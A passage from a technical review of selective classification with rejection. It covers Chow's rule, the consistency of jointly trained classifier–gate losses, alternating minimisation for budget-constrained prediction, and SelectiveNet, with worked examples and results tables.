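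The learned pair also had the lower error on every data set when the baseline's threshold was adjusted so that both methods rejected equally often. Some of these numbers can't be right, though. On australian, the baseline's error reportedly rises from 8.1% to 34.9% when its rejection rate rises from 13.6% to 17.2%, but raising the threshold only removes answers, so it can't add errors. On pima, rejecting 70% of inputs would add 0.175 to the loss, which is more than the reported total of 0.171. The main result on the first three data sets looks reliable, but it covers only kernel methods compared with a hinge-type baseline. A baseline that estimated probabilities would have been a harder test.

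### Why more than two classes cause trouble

Three years later, Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) tried to extend the method to K classes in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* and found an obstacle. Chow's rule depends only on the probability of the most likely class. With two classes, that probability also determines the other one, but with three or more it doesn't, so a jointly trained gate may respond to how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

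Their theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the minimiser to reject the right inputs, provided the surrogate is convex and smooth in the gate's score g, with positive curvature at g = 0. The condition concerns the slope of the expected loss at g = 0, with the class probabilities at x fixed and the classifier's scores at their best values. The gate accepts if this slope is negative, because the loss then falls as g increases, and rejects if it is positive. The slope must therefore change sign exactly where the top probability crosses 1 − c, so it must be zero whenever the largest class probability equals 1 − c, whatever the others are.

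Ni and colleagues checked this for a natural multiclass version of the exponential loss:

Σⱼ≠ᵧ exp(−α(fᵧ(x) − fⱼ(x) − g(x))) + c·exp(−β·g(x)),

where y is the true class and the sum runs over the others. Take three classes and c = 0.2. Inputs with class probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both lie exactly on the boundary of Chow's rule. The first lies on the gate's boundary only if β/α = 4, as in the boosting paper. The second requires β/α ≈ 6.66. No choice of constants satisfies both.

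The resulting mistakes are large. The formula implies that at a ratio of 4, the gate rejects an input with two equally likely rival classes unless the top probability is above about 0.93. At 6.66, it accepts any input with only two possible classes, even when they are equally likely. The gap between the two required ratios widens with the number of classes, K. At K = 100, the ratios are 4 and about 138.

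The failure occurs even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, so a bigger network would not fix it. Ni and colleagues proved a similar failure for logistic losses, but left open whether any loss for a classifier–gate pair is consistent.

Their alternative was plain thresholding. Train with cross-entropy and reject when the softmax response is at most 1 − c. For any classifier and any c between 0 and ½, they proved that

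excess cost ≤ √(2 × excess cross-entropy),

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function could achieve. The guarantee therefore also covers networks that only come close to the minimum of cross-entropy. One trained network serves every c, whereas the joint losses need retraining whenever the cost changes. The bound is loose at practical scales: an excess cross-entropy of 0.02 still allows an excess cost of 0.2. It also gives little comfort in the restricted case from 2016, because a linear model's excess cross-entropy may never get close to zero.

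The experiments used networks with a single hidden layer. One experiment, on synthetic data with eight classes, compared two versions of a joint logistic loss, one with a constant expected to make the classifier accept too much and the other with a constant expected to make it reject too much. With 10,000 examples per class, the rejection rates were as follows.

| Rejection cost | Joint, tends to accept | Joint, tends to reject | Cross-entropy with threshold |
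|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25.4% | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 23.2% | 28.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 28.8% | 17.3% |

The first joint version stopped rejecting altogether at the higher rejection costs c. The second rejected more at c = 0.4 than at c = 0.2, although a working gate should reject less as c rises. It did not reject too much at every c, since at 0.2 it rejected less than the threshold did. Cross-entropy came closest to the lowest possible total cost at every c.

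On five public data sets, cross-entropy with a threshold was the best method or competitive with the best. Joint training failed most clearly on yeast, a hard ten-class problem with 1,000 training examples. Models trained with either joint loss rejected every test input, even at c = 0.4, where the cross-entropy model still classified some inputs, with 76.6% accuracy. On the other data sets the differences were often small, and on letter (26 classes) one of the joint losses did about as well as cross-entropy. The joint losses had an additional constant to tune and, in one case, a non-convex objective, so inconsistency may not explain all of their poor results.

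### Losses that remove the obstacle

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* answered the open question in 2023. Mao and colleagues start from losses of the form

ℓ(f, x, y)·exp(α·g(x)) + Ψ(c)·exp(−β·g(x)),

where ℓ is an ordinary classification loss and Ψ is an increasing function. They first prove a negative result close to Ni's. No useful guarantee is possible unless the lowest expected value of ℓ at each x depends only on the probability of the likeliest class, in a way that matches Ψ, α and β.

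Cross-entropy fails this test. Its lowest expected value is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is 0.50 for (0.8, 0.2, 0) and 0.64 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the softmax probability of the true class, passes. Its lowest expected value is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the top probability, and so it equals 0.2 in both cases. With α = β and Ψ(c) = c, the best gate score is then

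g(x) = (1/2α)·log( c / (1 − p(x)) ),

which is positive exactly when 1 − p(x) < c. This is Chow's rule again.

A margin loss and a hinge loss whose class scores must sum to zero also pass the test. Mao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess rejection cost for all three losses, provided the families can produce any real score at any input, as standard networks can. The bound contains correction terms that vanish for unrestricted families but generally not for restricted ones, so it answers Ni's question more cleanly than it does the original problem of the linear classifier.

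These losses are hard to optimise in practice. For mean absolute error, the gradient on the true class's score is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the softmax probability of that class. A new network with 100 classes starts near q = 0.01, so the gradient is about a hundredth of what cross-entropy would give. The margin loss is non-convex, and the paper describes the hinge loss's constraint as incompatible with the usual softmax. The bound for mean absolute error is also weak. With 100 classes, the surrogate loss would have to be within 0.0000000025 of its minimum to guarantee an excess cost below 0.01.

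Their two-stage method avoids most of this. It first trains the classifier with cross-entropy and freezes it. The gate then minimises

[f is wrong on x]·exp(g(x)) + c·exp(−g(x)),

where the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If e(x) is the frozen classifier's probability of error at x, the best score is ½·log(c/e(x)), so the gate accepts when e(x) < c. The second stage is in effect a two-class problem, with the classifier's mistakes as one of the classes. The number of original classes no longer matters to the gate, which is how the method escapes the obstacle.

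The two-stage guarantee adds the classifier's shortfall to the gate's. It requires a gate family that can both accept and reject at every input, and a consistency bound for the loss used in each stage. The guarantee again includes correction terms for restricted families. Here those terms obscure the usual drawback of training the gate afterwards, which is that a limited classifier may do worse on easy inputs to do better on ones the gate will reject.

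Mao and colleagues also prove that if some pair in the two families has zero cost and the scores can be scaled up freely, both methods reach zero cost in the limit. When c is fixed and positive, this result again applies only to problems that need no rejections.

They experimentally compared the two methods with two earlier losses for networks with a reject label. SVHN consists of photographed house-number digits. The final column is the cost of rejecting every input.

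| Data | Better reject-label loss | One-stage gate | Two-stage gate | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.61% | 2.22% | 0.94% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.62% | 3.64% | 3.31% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.40% | 14.99% | 9.23% | 15% |

The two-stage gate performed best on all three. Despite its guarantee, the one-stage gate did practically no better on CIFAR-100 than a system that never answers.

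This comparison left out a plain threshold, relying on an earlier paper's finding that thresholds did worse than reject-label losses. Older results suggest that the omission matters. The VGG-16 network that Geifman and El-Yaniv thresholded in 2017 had 84.7% coverage on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% error on the answers. At the same rejection cost of 0.05, its total loss is about 2.0%, well below the two-stage gate's 3.31%. On CIFAR-100, one of their thresholds gives about 10.1% at a cost of 0.15, slightly worse than the two-stage gate, although that threshold wasn't chosen for this cost. The networks and training differed, so these figures don't compare the methods fairly, but the two-stage results are no evidence that a learned gate beats a threshold on the same network.

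### From one gate to several classifiers

The 2025 thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* keeps the same condition on one-stage losses. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) extend this approach by replacing the gate with a router that chooses among several classifiers with different costs. They train the router and all the classifiers together. The loss is the cost of the chosen classifier, plus 1 if its answer is wrong. Rejection is the special case with two classifiers, where the first has cost zero and can be wrong, and the second has cost c and always gives the true label.

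The surrogate weights each classifier's hinge loss by the probability that the router chooses that classifier. The hinge loss again requires class scores that sum to zero. Its lowest expected value depends only on the probability of the most likely class, so it avoids Ni's obstacle in the same way as mean absolute error. For T classifiers and K classes, Liu and colleagues prove that the excess cost is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss.

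This bound is linear, whereas the one for mean absolute error involves a square root. With ten classes and one gate, the surrogate must be within about 0.0006 of its minimum for the bound to guarantee an excess cost below 0.01, compared with 0.00000025 for mean absolute error. The theorem measures excess cost against the best unrestricted classifiers and router, so it does not settle the restricted case either. A second theorem covers cascades, which try the classifiers in order of cost and decide after each one whether to stop. It also assumes that, given the original input and the information at the current stage, information from earlier stages does not help predict the label.

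Liu and colleagues also point out that a router can need more labelled data than the classifiers do. After training, they therefore use unlabelled inputs to correct the router's decisions, and they report that this helps when labels are scarce.

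## Training a gate and a classifier in turns

Liu and colleagues also give a practical reason for training the classifiers and router together. Separate training wastes data because each classifier learns from the whole input space, although the router may send it only a small part. But joint training is circular, since the best gate depends on where the classifier errs, and the best classifier depends on which inputs the gate lets through.

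*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) shows how much this can matter in an example with 72 data points. The target curve switches between two shapes, the model can fit only one shape at a time, and a gate may pass any input to a human expert. A model trained on all the data and used alone has an average loss of 0.0053. Adding the best gate for that model lowers the loss to 0.0020, and training the two in turns lowers it to 0.0009. But the new model with the old gate has a loss of 0.0031, because the old gate still sends it inputs that it is no longer trained to fit.

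Alternating minimisation deals with the circularity by fixing one part, finding the best version of the other, and then swapping.

### An expensive model, a cheap model and a gate

In *Adaptive Classification for Prediction Under a Budget*, Nan and Saligrama (2017) used this approach to make predictions with fewer resources. They start with a fixed model, f₀, which is accurate but resource-intensive. They then train a less resource-intensive model, f₁, and a gate that decides which model answers. Rejected inputs go to f₀, so every input gets a label. In *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, Gangrade and colleagues call this kind of problem budget learning and describe it as a restricted form of selective classification. Nan and Saligrama used linear functions or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) for f₁ and the gate, not deep networks.

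The cost here comes mainly from obtaining features. In a search-ranking data set from Yahoo, computing one feature takes between 1 and 200 units of processor time. The system obtains each feature only once per input, so a gate that reads the same features as f₁ adds no feature cost. The companion preprint, *Dynamic Model Selection for Prediction Under a Budget* (Nan and Saligrama, 2017), also describes a small device that runs f₁ and the gate and sends hard inputs to f₀ on a remote server.

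If both models are fixed, the ideal rule is to use f₀ whenever f₁'s extra loss outweighs the saving. But computing that extra loss takes the true label and f₀'s answer, and the gate has neither. Nan and Saligrama therefore separate the ideal assignment from the gate. For each training example i, an auxiliary variable qᵢ gives the probability of assigning it to f₀, and this may depend on the label. The gate outputs its own probability sᵢ from the input alone and learns to imitate qᵢ. If ℓ₀ᵢ and ℓ₁ᵢ are the losses of the two models, the objective is the average of

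(1 − qᵢ)·ℓ₁ᵢ + qᵢ·ℓ₀ᵢ + KL(qᵢ ‖ sᵢ)

plus a penalty for the features that f₁ and the gate use. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the gate matches the assignment and grows as they move apart. The average qᵢ must stay below a limit P, the largest share of examples that may go to f₀.

### The two steps

The first step fixes the models and the gate and updates the assignment. The losses are log losses, so ℓ₀ᵢ = −log p₀ᵢ and ℓ₁ᵢ = −log p₁ᵢ, where p₀ᵢ and p₁ᵢ are the probabilities that the models give to the true label. The best assignment is then

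qᵢ = sᵢp₀ᵢ / (sᵢp₀ᵢ + e^β·(1 − sᵢ)p₁ᵢ).

Here β is zero if the average qᵢ is within the limit P, and otherwise just large enough to bring the average down to P. Suppose the gate outputs 0.5 for an example, f₀ gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and f₁ gives it 0.3. With β = 0, the example goes to f₀ with probability 0.75. If the average qᵢ is above P and β has to rise to log 3, that probability falls to 0.5.

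When β = 0, this is Bayes' rule, the same calculation as in the expectation–maximisation algorithm for mixtures of experts, in which a gate divides the inputs among several predictors. Nguyen's *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* similarly builds a limit on human experts' workload into the assignment step.

The second step fixes every qᵢ and refits f₁ and the gate. In the linear version, f₁ is a logistic regression that gives each example the weight 1 − qᵢ, and the gate is a logistic regression with qᵢ as its target. The feature penalty connects the two regressions by adding up √(a² + b²) over all features, where a and b are the feature's weights in f₁ and in the gate. If f₁ gives a feature a weight of 3, a gate weight of 0.3 adds 0.015 to the penalty, compared with 0.3 for a feature that f₁ ignores. The tree version adds small trees to f₁ and the gate one at a time, and adds a penalty for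 each feature the first time a tree uses it.

If each step finds the exact minimum, the objective cannot rise. It is also never negative, so its value must converge. Exact minimisation is realistic for the linear version, where both steps are convex problems, but the tree version only approximates the second step. *Shifted asymmetric Laplace mixtures of experts* (2026) makes a similar argument for a gated mixture of statistical models. That argument requires only one update of each part per round, as long as neither update worsens the objective.

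The objective may still settle above its minimum. It is not jointly convex in the probabilities, although Nan and Saligrama state a lemma in the companion preprint that it is. Joint convexity would rule out poor local solutions for sufficiently flexible models. Suppose f₀ is certain of the true label, and the probability of assigning the example to f₁, the gate's probability of choosing f₁, and p₁ all equal t. The objective is then −t log t. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint of an interval than at both ends, but this one is 0.35 at t = 0.5, compared with 0.32 at t = 0.2 and 0.18 at t = 0.8.

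### Two rounds by hand

A made-up example shows the steps at work. There are six inputs in a row. The expensive model has zero loss on all of them, but it may take at most three. The cheap model is one of four candidates, with these losses:

| Cheap model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
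| C | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The gate has a single cut-off and sends every input on one side of it to f₀. To keep the arithmetic simple, each assignment is all or nothing, using features adds no penalty, and each disagreement between gate and assignment adds 0.2 in place of the KL term. The objective is the sum of losses and penalties over the six inputs. A has the lowest total loss, so it is the natural starting point, along with a gate that sends nothing to f₀.

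| Step | Assigned to f₀ | Cheap model | Gate sends | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | none | 3.6 |
| Round 1, assignment | 1, 2, 5 | A | none | 1.9 |
| Round 1, refit | 1, 2, 5 | B | 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Round 2, assignment | 1, 2, 3 | B | 1, 2 | 0.7 |
| Round 2, refit | 1, 2, 3 | C | 1, 2, 3 | 0.3 |

In round 1, the assignment step picks the three inputs on which A does worst. The gate can't reproduce that pattern, so it sends inputs 1 and 2 but not input 5. In round 2, B does worse on input 3 than on input 5, so input 3 replaces input 5 in the assignment, which the gate can now match exactly. A third round changes nothing. Using A with the final gate would have given 1.4, so a third of the total drop from 3.6 to 0.3 comes from replacing the classifier.

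If training starts with D and a gate that sends away inputs 4, 5 and 6, the objective is 1.2, and neither step can lower it. The assignment stays the same because D is much worse on the inputs the gate sends away. The refit keeps D because C would have a loss of 3.9 on inputs 1 to 3. Reaching 0.3 would require changing the classifier and the assignment at the same time, which the method never does. The usual remedy, which *Generative Models* (2026) describes for expectation–maximisation, is to run the algorithm from several starting points.

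### What the method saved

The starting point also mattered in Nan and Saligrama's own experiments. They built a problem with four clusters of points and two features that cost 1 each. A simpler method that chose features before training the gate picked the first feature and could handle only one cluster at low cost. Alternation could pick the second feature and handle two clusters at low cost, but they report only that it "often" did so from random starts. They give average costs of 1.75 for the simpler method and 1.5 for alternation, which are correct for clusters of equal size. With the cluster sizes in their training data, the averages would be 1.71 and 1.57.

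They then tested the method on five real data sets, with a random forest or a kernel support vector machine as f₀. The tree version kept within 1% of the best accuracy while cutting the average feature cost as follows:

| Data set | Number of features | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 16 | 31% |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 50 | 63% |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, merged into two classes | 400 | 12% |
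| Yahoo search ranking | 519 | 58% |

It also had a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than GreedyMiser, which builds boosted trees with a penalty for using features, and BudgetPrune, which prunes a random forest. Only the Yahoo data set had real feature costs; in the others, every feature was assigned a cost of 1. None of the baselines put a threshold on the low-cost model's confidence, so the experiments don't show that the gate needed training.

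### The comparison with a threshold

Three years later, Saligrama co-wrote a paper that made this comparison, *Budget Learning via Bracketing* (Gangrade, Acar and Saligrama, 2020). The paper argues that gating makes the problem non-convex because it multiplies two unknown functions, the gate and the local classifier. It also argues that earlier methods either train inefficiently or rely on approximations that are hard to justify.

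Their alternative for two-class problems trains two local classifiers separately. One should almost never answer 1 when the cloud model answers 0, and the other should almost never answer 0 when the cloud model answers 1. If the two agree, the device uses their answer. Otherwise, it asks the cloud. Any gate and classifier can be rewritten as such a pair, so the method is no less expressive.

The two test tasks were telling odd from even handwritten digits and telling apart two random CIFAR-10 classes. The local model was linear for the digits and a tiny convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The target was agreement with the cloud model over all inputs, including those sent to it. The table shows the share of inputs each method sent to the cloud, so lower is better.

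| Method | Digits, 98% target | Digits, 99.5% target | CIFAR pairs, 98% target | CIFAR pairs, 99.5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-sided classifiers | 29.9% | 45.7% | 21.4% | 36.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 35.8% | 65.3% | 27.6% | 51.0% |
| SelectiveNet | 42.3% | 65.8% | 25.7% | 43.6% |
| Convex loss of Cortes and colleagues | 65.1% | 78.5% | 34.5% | 62.0% |
| Alternating minimisation | 60.4% | 83.0% | 61.1% | 85.4% |

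Alternation did much worse than the threshold in every case. The linear digit model alone agreed with the cloud on 89.8% of inputs, so sending the cloud a random 80% or so of inputs would have raised agreement to 98%. Alternation still had to send 60%, and its agreement on the test data was slightly below target.

The linear gate probably explains part of the result on the digits, because it can't accept inputs at both extremes as a threshold does. It can't explain the CIFAR result, where the gate was a small network. Gangrade and colleagues also stopped alternation after at most 10 rounds, compared with 50 for the linear version in one of the 2017 experiments, so more rounds may have improved their results somewhat.

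### Alternation with deep networks

Alternation did better once researchers adapted it to deep networks. In each batch, Okati and colleagues compare the model's loss with the human's and take a gradient step on only the examples where the model does best relative to the human. They train a gate only at the end, to imitate the final assignment of examples to model or human. On tweets and galaxy images, the best version of their method had a lower error than a confidence-based method and three other baselines.

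In *Efficient Edge Inference by Selective Query*, Kag, Fedorov and colleagues (2023) train three parts in turn: a gate, a small network on a device and a large one in the cloud. The gate learns to recognise images that the small network gets wrong and the large one gets right. The researchers give double weight to the images the small network keeps but still train it on the others, which gives it some protection when the gate makes a mistake.

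Kag and colleagues found that a threshold on entropy beat Nan and Saligrama's method and several others. They blame the lack of a training target for the gate on each example, but this doesn't fit the 2017 method well, since qᵢ is such a target. Their own method did beat the threshold. On ImageNet with a tiny microcontroller, at an average delay of 1.4 seconds, accuracy rose in stages:

- 74.7% with the entropy threshold
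- 76.3% with a trained gate and both networks fixed
- 77.7% after also retraining the small network
- 77.9% after retraining the large one as well

About half of the gain therefore needed no joint training. When the small network had to abstain instead of sending images to the cloud, one version was 78.6% accurate on the 80% of images it answered, compared with 75.6% for the entropy threshold. Entropy may be a weak baseline, though, because it ranked answers worse than softmax response did on both networks in Cattelan and Silva's table.

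Most later deep methods update the gate and classifier at the same time. Alternation is attractive when each refit is quick and exact, as with linear models. For a deep network, each full refit is another training run that is not guaranteed to find the minimum. If the gate and classifier share layers, it is also hard to change one without affecting the other.

Gradient descent avoids the repeated refits. For one input, the loss is (1 − s)·ℓ₁ + s·ℓ₀, where s is the gate's probability of rejecting. Its derivative is 1 − s with respect to the classifier's loss ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ − ℓ₁ with respect to s, so one backward pass gives the updates for both the classifier and the gate. SelectiveNet is trained this way, which Gangrade and colleagues describe as ignoring the non-convexity.

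The problem from the six-input example remains, however. When s is close to 1 for an input, the classifier gets almost no gradient from that input and stops learning it. The classifier's loss on the input stays high, so training pushes the gate to keep rejecting it.

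## SelectiveNet: a gate built into the network

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), who had earlier put a risk guarantee on softmax response, built a gate into a deep network in *SelectiveNet*. They train the gate and the classifier together by gradient descent, for a coverage that the user picks in advance. They motivate this with an exam that has ten questions, one per course topic, and requires each student to answer five. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice will probably do better, and a network trained to answer only 80% of its inputs might likewise gain by concentrating on those.

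### Three heads on one body

Most of SelectiveNet is an ordinary network, which they call the main body. For images they used VGG-16, slightly reduced to suit small pictures. Three small output blocks, or heads, all read the body's last layer:

- The prediction head f is a softmax layer that outputs the class probabilities.
- The selection head g is the gate. It has a hidden layer of 512 neurons and then a single neuron with a sigmoid, which squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1.
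- The auxiliary head h is a second softmax layer for the same classes as f. It exists only for training, and the finished system discards it.

At test time the network outputs f's label if g(x) is at least 0.5, and abstains otherwise.

During training the gate makes no yes-or-no decisions. Its output serves as a weight. Let ℓᵢ be the cross-entropy loss of f on training example i, and gᵢ the gate's output. For m examples, the soft versions of coverage and selective risk are

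φ = (1/m) Σ gᵢ  and  r = Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ.

With target coverage c, the loss for the classifier and the gate is

r + λ·max(0, c − φ)².

The penalty is one-sided: it is zero whenever coverage reaches the target. The full training loss adds the auxiliary head's ordinary average loss over all examples:

α·[r + λ·max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α)·(1/m) Σ ℓᵢ(h).

Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ = 32, which they found large enough to hold the coverage, and α = 0.5, which they did not tune.

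The auxiliary head h is meant to keep the classifier learning from inputs that the gate rejects. Alternating minimisation has the same problem, in that the classifier stops learning from those inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that without h, the network would focus on a fraction c of the training set before it had learned accurate low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong subset. In his slides *Uncertainty and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman adds that a low target coverage leaves few effective training examples, so the network's body needs the remaining examples as regularisation.

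The weights in the loss show roughly how much h helps. At 80% coverage, a fully accepted example (gᵢ = 1) has a weight of 0.625/m through f and 0.5/m through h. A fully rejected example (gᵢ = 0) has only the 0.5/m through h, so it still counts 44% as much as an accepted one in training the body to classify. It doesn't train the prediction head, but that head is a single layer, which is much easier to relearn than the whole network.

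The 2019 paper reports no experiment without the auxiliary head, h. It mentions that a very small α gives a poor selective risk, but a small α gives h more weight, so this result is little evidence of what would happen without it.

### What the gate learns

The loss looks as if it could teach the gate almost anything about an input. Differentiating it shows that the gate responds to one number. The derivative of the selective loss with respect to gᵢ is

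(1/m)·[(ℓᵢ − r)/φ − 2λ·max(0, c − φ)].

Gradient descent raises gᵢ when this is negative. While coverage is below the target, that happens when

ℓᵢ < r + 2λφ(c − φ).

So the gate learns to accept examples whose loss is below a moving cut-off. With r = 0.05, c = 0.80 and a current coverage of 0.79, the cut-off is 0.05 + 64 × 0.79 × 0.01, or about 0.56, so the gate's output rises for examples where f gives the true class a probability above about 0.57. Once coverage reaches the target, the cut-off drops to r, and the gate starts to reject all examples with an above-average loss.

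These two forces balance when coverage is slightly below the target. Suppose five training examples have fixed losses of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 2.00, the target is 80%, and every gate value starts at 0.8. The cut-off is then the average loss, 0.51, so the first four gate values rise and the fifth falls. As the fifth nears zero, r drops to about 0.14, which puts the fourth example above the cut-off. Its gate value starts to fall too, but this pushes coverage below 80% and triggers the penalty. The fourth value settles at about 0.97, with coverage at 79.5% and the cut-off at exactly 0.40.

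With λ = 32, a shortfall of one percentage point moves the cut-off by half a unit of loss, so the soft coverage stays close to the target. The penalty is weaker when the target is low. At zero coverage it is λc², which is 20.5 for a target of 80% but only 0.32 for a target of 10%. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) saw the method fail on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at targets of 20% and below.

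(The code may differ a little from the formula. justincosentino (2020), in *Selective loss function from SelectiveNet*, a reimplementation on GitHub, leaves out the division by coverage and asks in a comment why "they" do not normalise, which hints that the original code leaves it out as well. The cut-off would then be 2λ(c − φ), or 0.64 in the example above instead of 0.56. The gate would still be sorting examples by their loss.)

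The gate receives the input but not the label, so the best it can do is predict the average loss on inputs that look like x. This is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where p are the true class probabilities and q are the outputs of f. If f's outputs are right, this average loss is their entropy, so the prediction head has already computed what the gate has to learn. Feng and colleagues make the same connection when they recommend entropy as a stand-in for the unknown loss. With two classes, ranking inputs by softmax response gives the same order of confidence as ranking them by entropy.

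With more than two classes, sorting inputs by entropy can give a different order from sorting them by probability of error, which puts the gate at a disadvantage. The class probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which were a problem for the joint losses of 2016, have entropies of 0.50 and 0.64. A gate with a cut-off of 0.56 accepts the first and rejects the second, although the classifier is wrong 20% of the time on both and Chow's rule treats them alike. SelectiveNet therefore has the same obstacle that Ni and colleagues found, because its gate sorts by cross-entropy and the user cares about errors.

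A separate gate could still be useful if f's probabilities had errors that the gate could detect. The gate has its own hidden layer and takes all 512 features as input, so it might learn that the classifier tends to misclassify a certain kind of image. But it can learn this only from training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and there may be hardly any left. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* points out that training accuracy on simpler datasets can approach 100%. The training losses then shrink towards zero, and a gate that learns from them gets little information about which images are hard.

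That paper's remedy is to add the term μ·(g(x) − s(x))², where s(x) is the softmax response, optionally raised to a power. This ties the gate to a score it would otherwise have to learn independently. It's a reasonable way to keep the two consistent, but the softmax responses also come from training images, on which an overfitted classifier is nearly always confident. The paper reports better results than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and Stanford Cars.

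### The original results

Geifman and El-Yaniv found that SelectiveNet had an advantage over a plain softmax-response threshold on all three of their image datasets, which would be unexpected if the gate mostly duplicated softmax response. Their baseline was a network with the same body, trained normally at full coverage. The table gives the selective risk, in per cent, for SelectiveNet (SN) and softmax response (SR).

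| Coverage | CIFAR-10, SN | CIFAR-10, SR | SVHN, SN | SVHN, SR | Cats vs. Dogs, SN | Cats vs. Dogs, SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16 | 4.55 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 2.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.43 | 1.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.48 | 0.63 | – | – | – | – |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 | – | – | – | – |

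SelectiveNet had the lower risk everywhere except on SVHN at 95% coverage, where the two were practically equal. The large relative gains come from small differences in the number of errors. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet got about 69 of 8,000 answers wrong on CIFAR-10, against 84 for the threshold, and about 14 of 4,000 on Cats vs. Dogs, against 27. The score from 2017, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off, did about as well as softmax response on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and somewhat better on Cats vs. Dogs at 80% coverage.

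Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their own implementation, also on VGG-16. SelectiveNet again had the lower risk at every coverage, by a smaller margin: 2.49% against 2.63% at 90% coverage, 0.86% against 0.99% at 80%, and 0.42% against 0.55% at 70%. So the CIFAR-10 result is probably real. Gangrade and colleagues later retested SelectiveNet with a ResNet.

The source of the gain is unclear from the 2019 tables because SelectiveNet changes both how the classifier is trained and how inputs are selected. Its lower risk could come from better labels, a better ranking of inputs, or both. The error of SelectiveNet's own prediction head at full coverage would be a natural check, but the tables give the same full-coverage figure for all methods (6.79% on CIFAR-10) and no separate figure for the networks trained at lower coverage targets.

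### Coverage that misses its target

The loss controls coverage on the training set, but coverage on new images can be quite different. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured coverage on new CIFAR-10 images for SelectiveNet, with the standard cut-off of 0.5, and for a softmax threshold they set on the training images.

| Target coverage | Softmax threshold, test coverage | SelectiveNet, test coverage |
|---|---|---|
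| 70% | 60.2% | 77.3% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 80.2% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| 85% | 72.1% | 85.3% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 87.7% |
| 95% | 82.3% | 91.0% |

The threshold missed the target coverage by 12 percentage points on average, and SelectiveNet missed it by 3.6. This is weak evidence for SelectiveNet, because the threshold was set on training images. A network is more confident on those, so the threshold will reject too many new images. It could be set on images the network hasn't trained on instead.

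SelectiveNet's own coverage is too high at low targets and too low at high targets, probably for two different reasons. The training penalty applies to the average gate value, while the test rule counts how many values reach 0.5. A gate that output 0.7 for every image would meet a 70% target exactly in training but accept every image at test time, which would explain the excess at low targets. The shortfall at high targets is more likely to come from the gate giving lower values to new images than to the training images.

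The fix is the same percentile rule that works for softmax response, which here replaces the cut-off of 0.5 with the 100(1 − c)th percentile of the gate's outputs on n new, unlabelled inputs. The new cut-off can be far from 0.5. It was 0.93 in one of Feng and colleagues' networks, trained on ImageNet-100 for 80% coverage. All the risks in the previous table come from networks calibrated this way.

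Geifman and El-Yaniv also bound how far the calibrated coverage can be from the target. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. The paper prints the probability of a miss larger than ε as at most 2·exp(2nε²). This lacks a minus sign, and as printed the bound is never below 2, which is useless for a probability. The correct expression is 2·exp(−2nε²). The next formula in the paper follows from the correct version: with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss is no larger than

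ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With 5,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, this is 1.9 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality requires a cut-off chosen before seeing the data, but here the cut-off comes from the same n inputs. The formula still holds as long as few inputs tie at the cut-off, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all cut-offs at once and has the same right-hand side.

### Does each coverage need its own network?

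The target coverage c is part of the loss, so SelectiveNet in principle needs a new network for each coverage. Feng and colleagues report that on ImageNet-100 each SelectiveNet run takes 2.75 days, while a network with a reject output takes 2 days and can be used at every coverage. Running SelectiveNet at their ten coverage levels would take about four weeks of computing for a single set of random seeds.

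Calibration can adapt a network trained for one coverage to another. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried all combinations of five target coverages on CIFAR-10, averaging three runs for each. The last row of the table repeats the ordinary network's results for comparison.

| Trained for | Risk at 70% | Risk at 75% | Risk at 80% | Risk at 85% | Risk at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.48 | 2.65 |
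| 75% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 1.42 | 2.40 |
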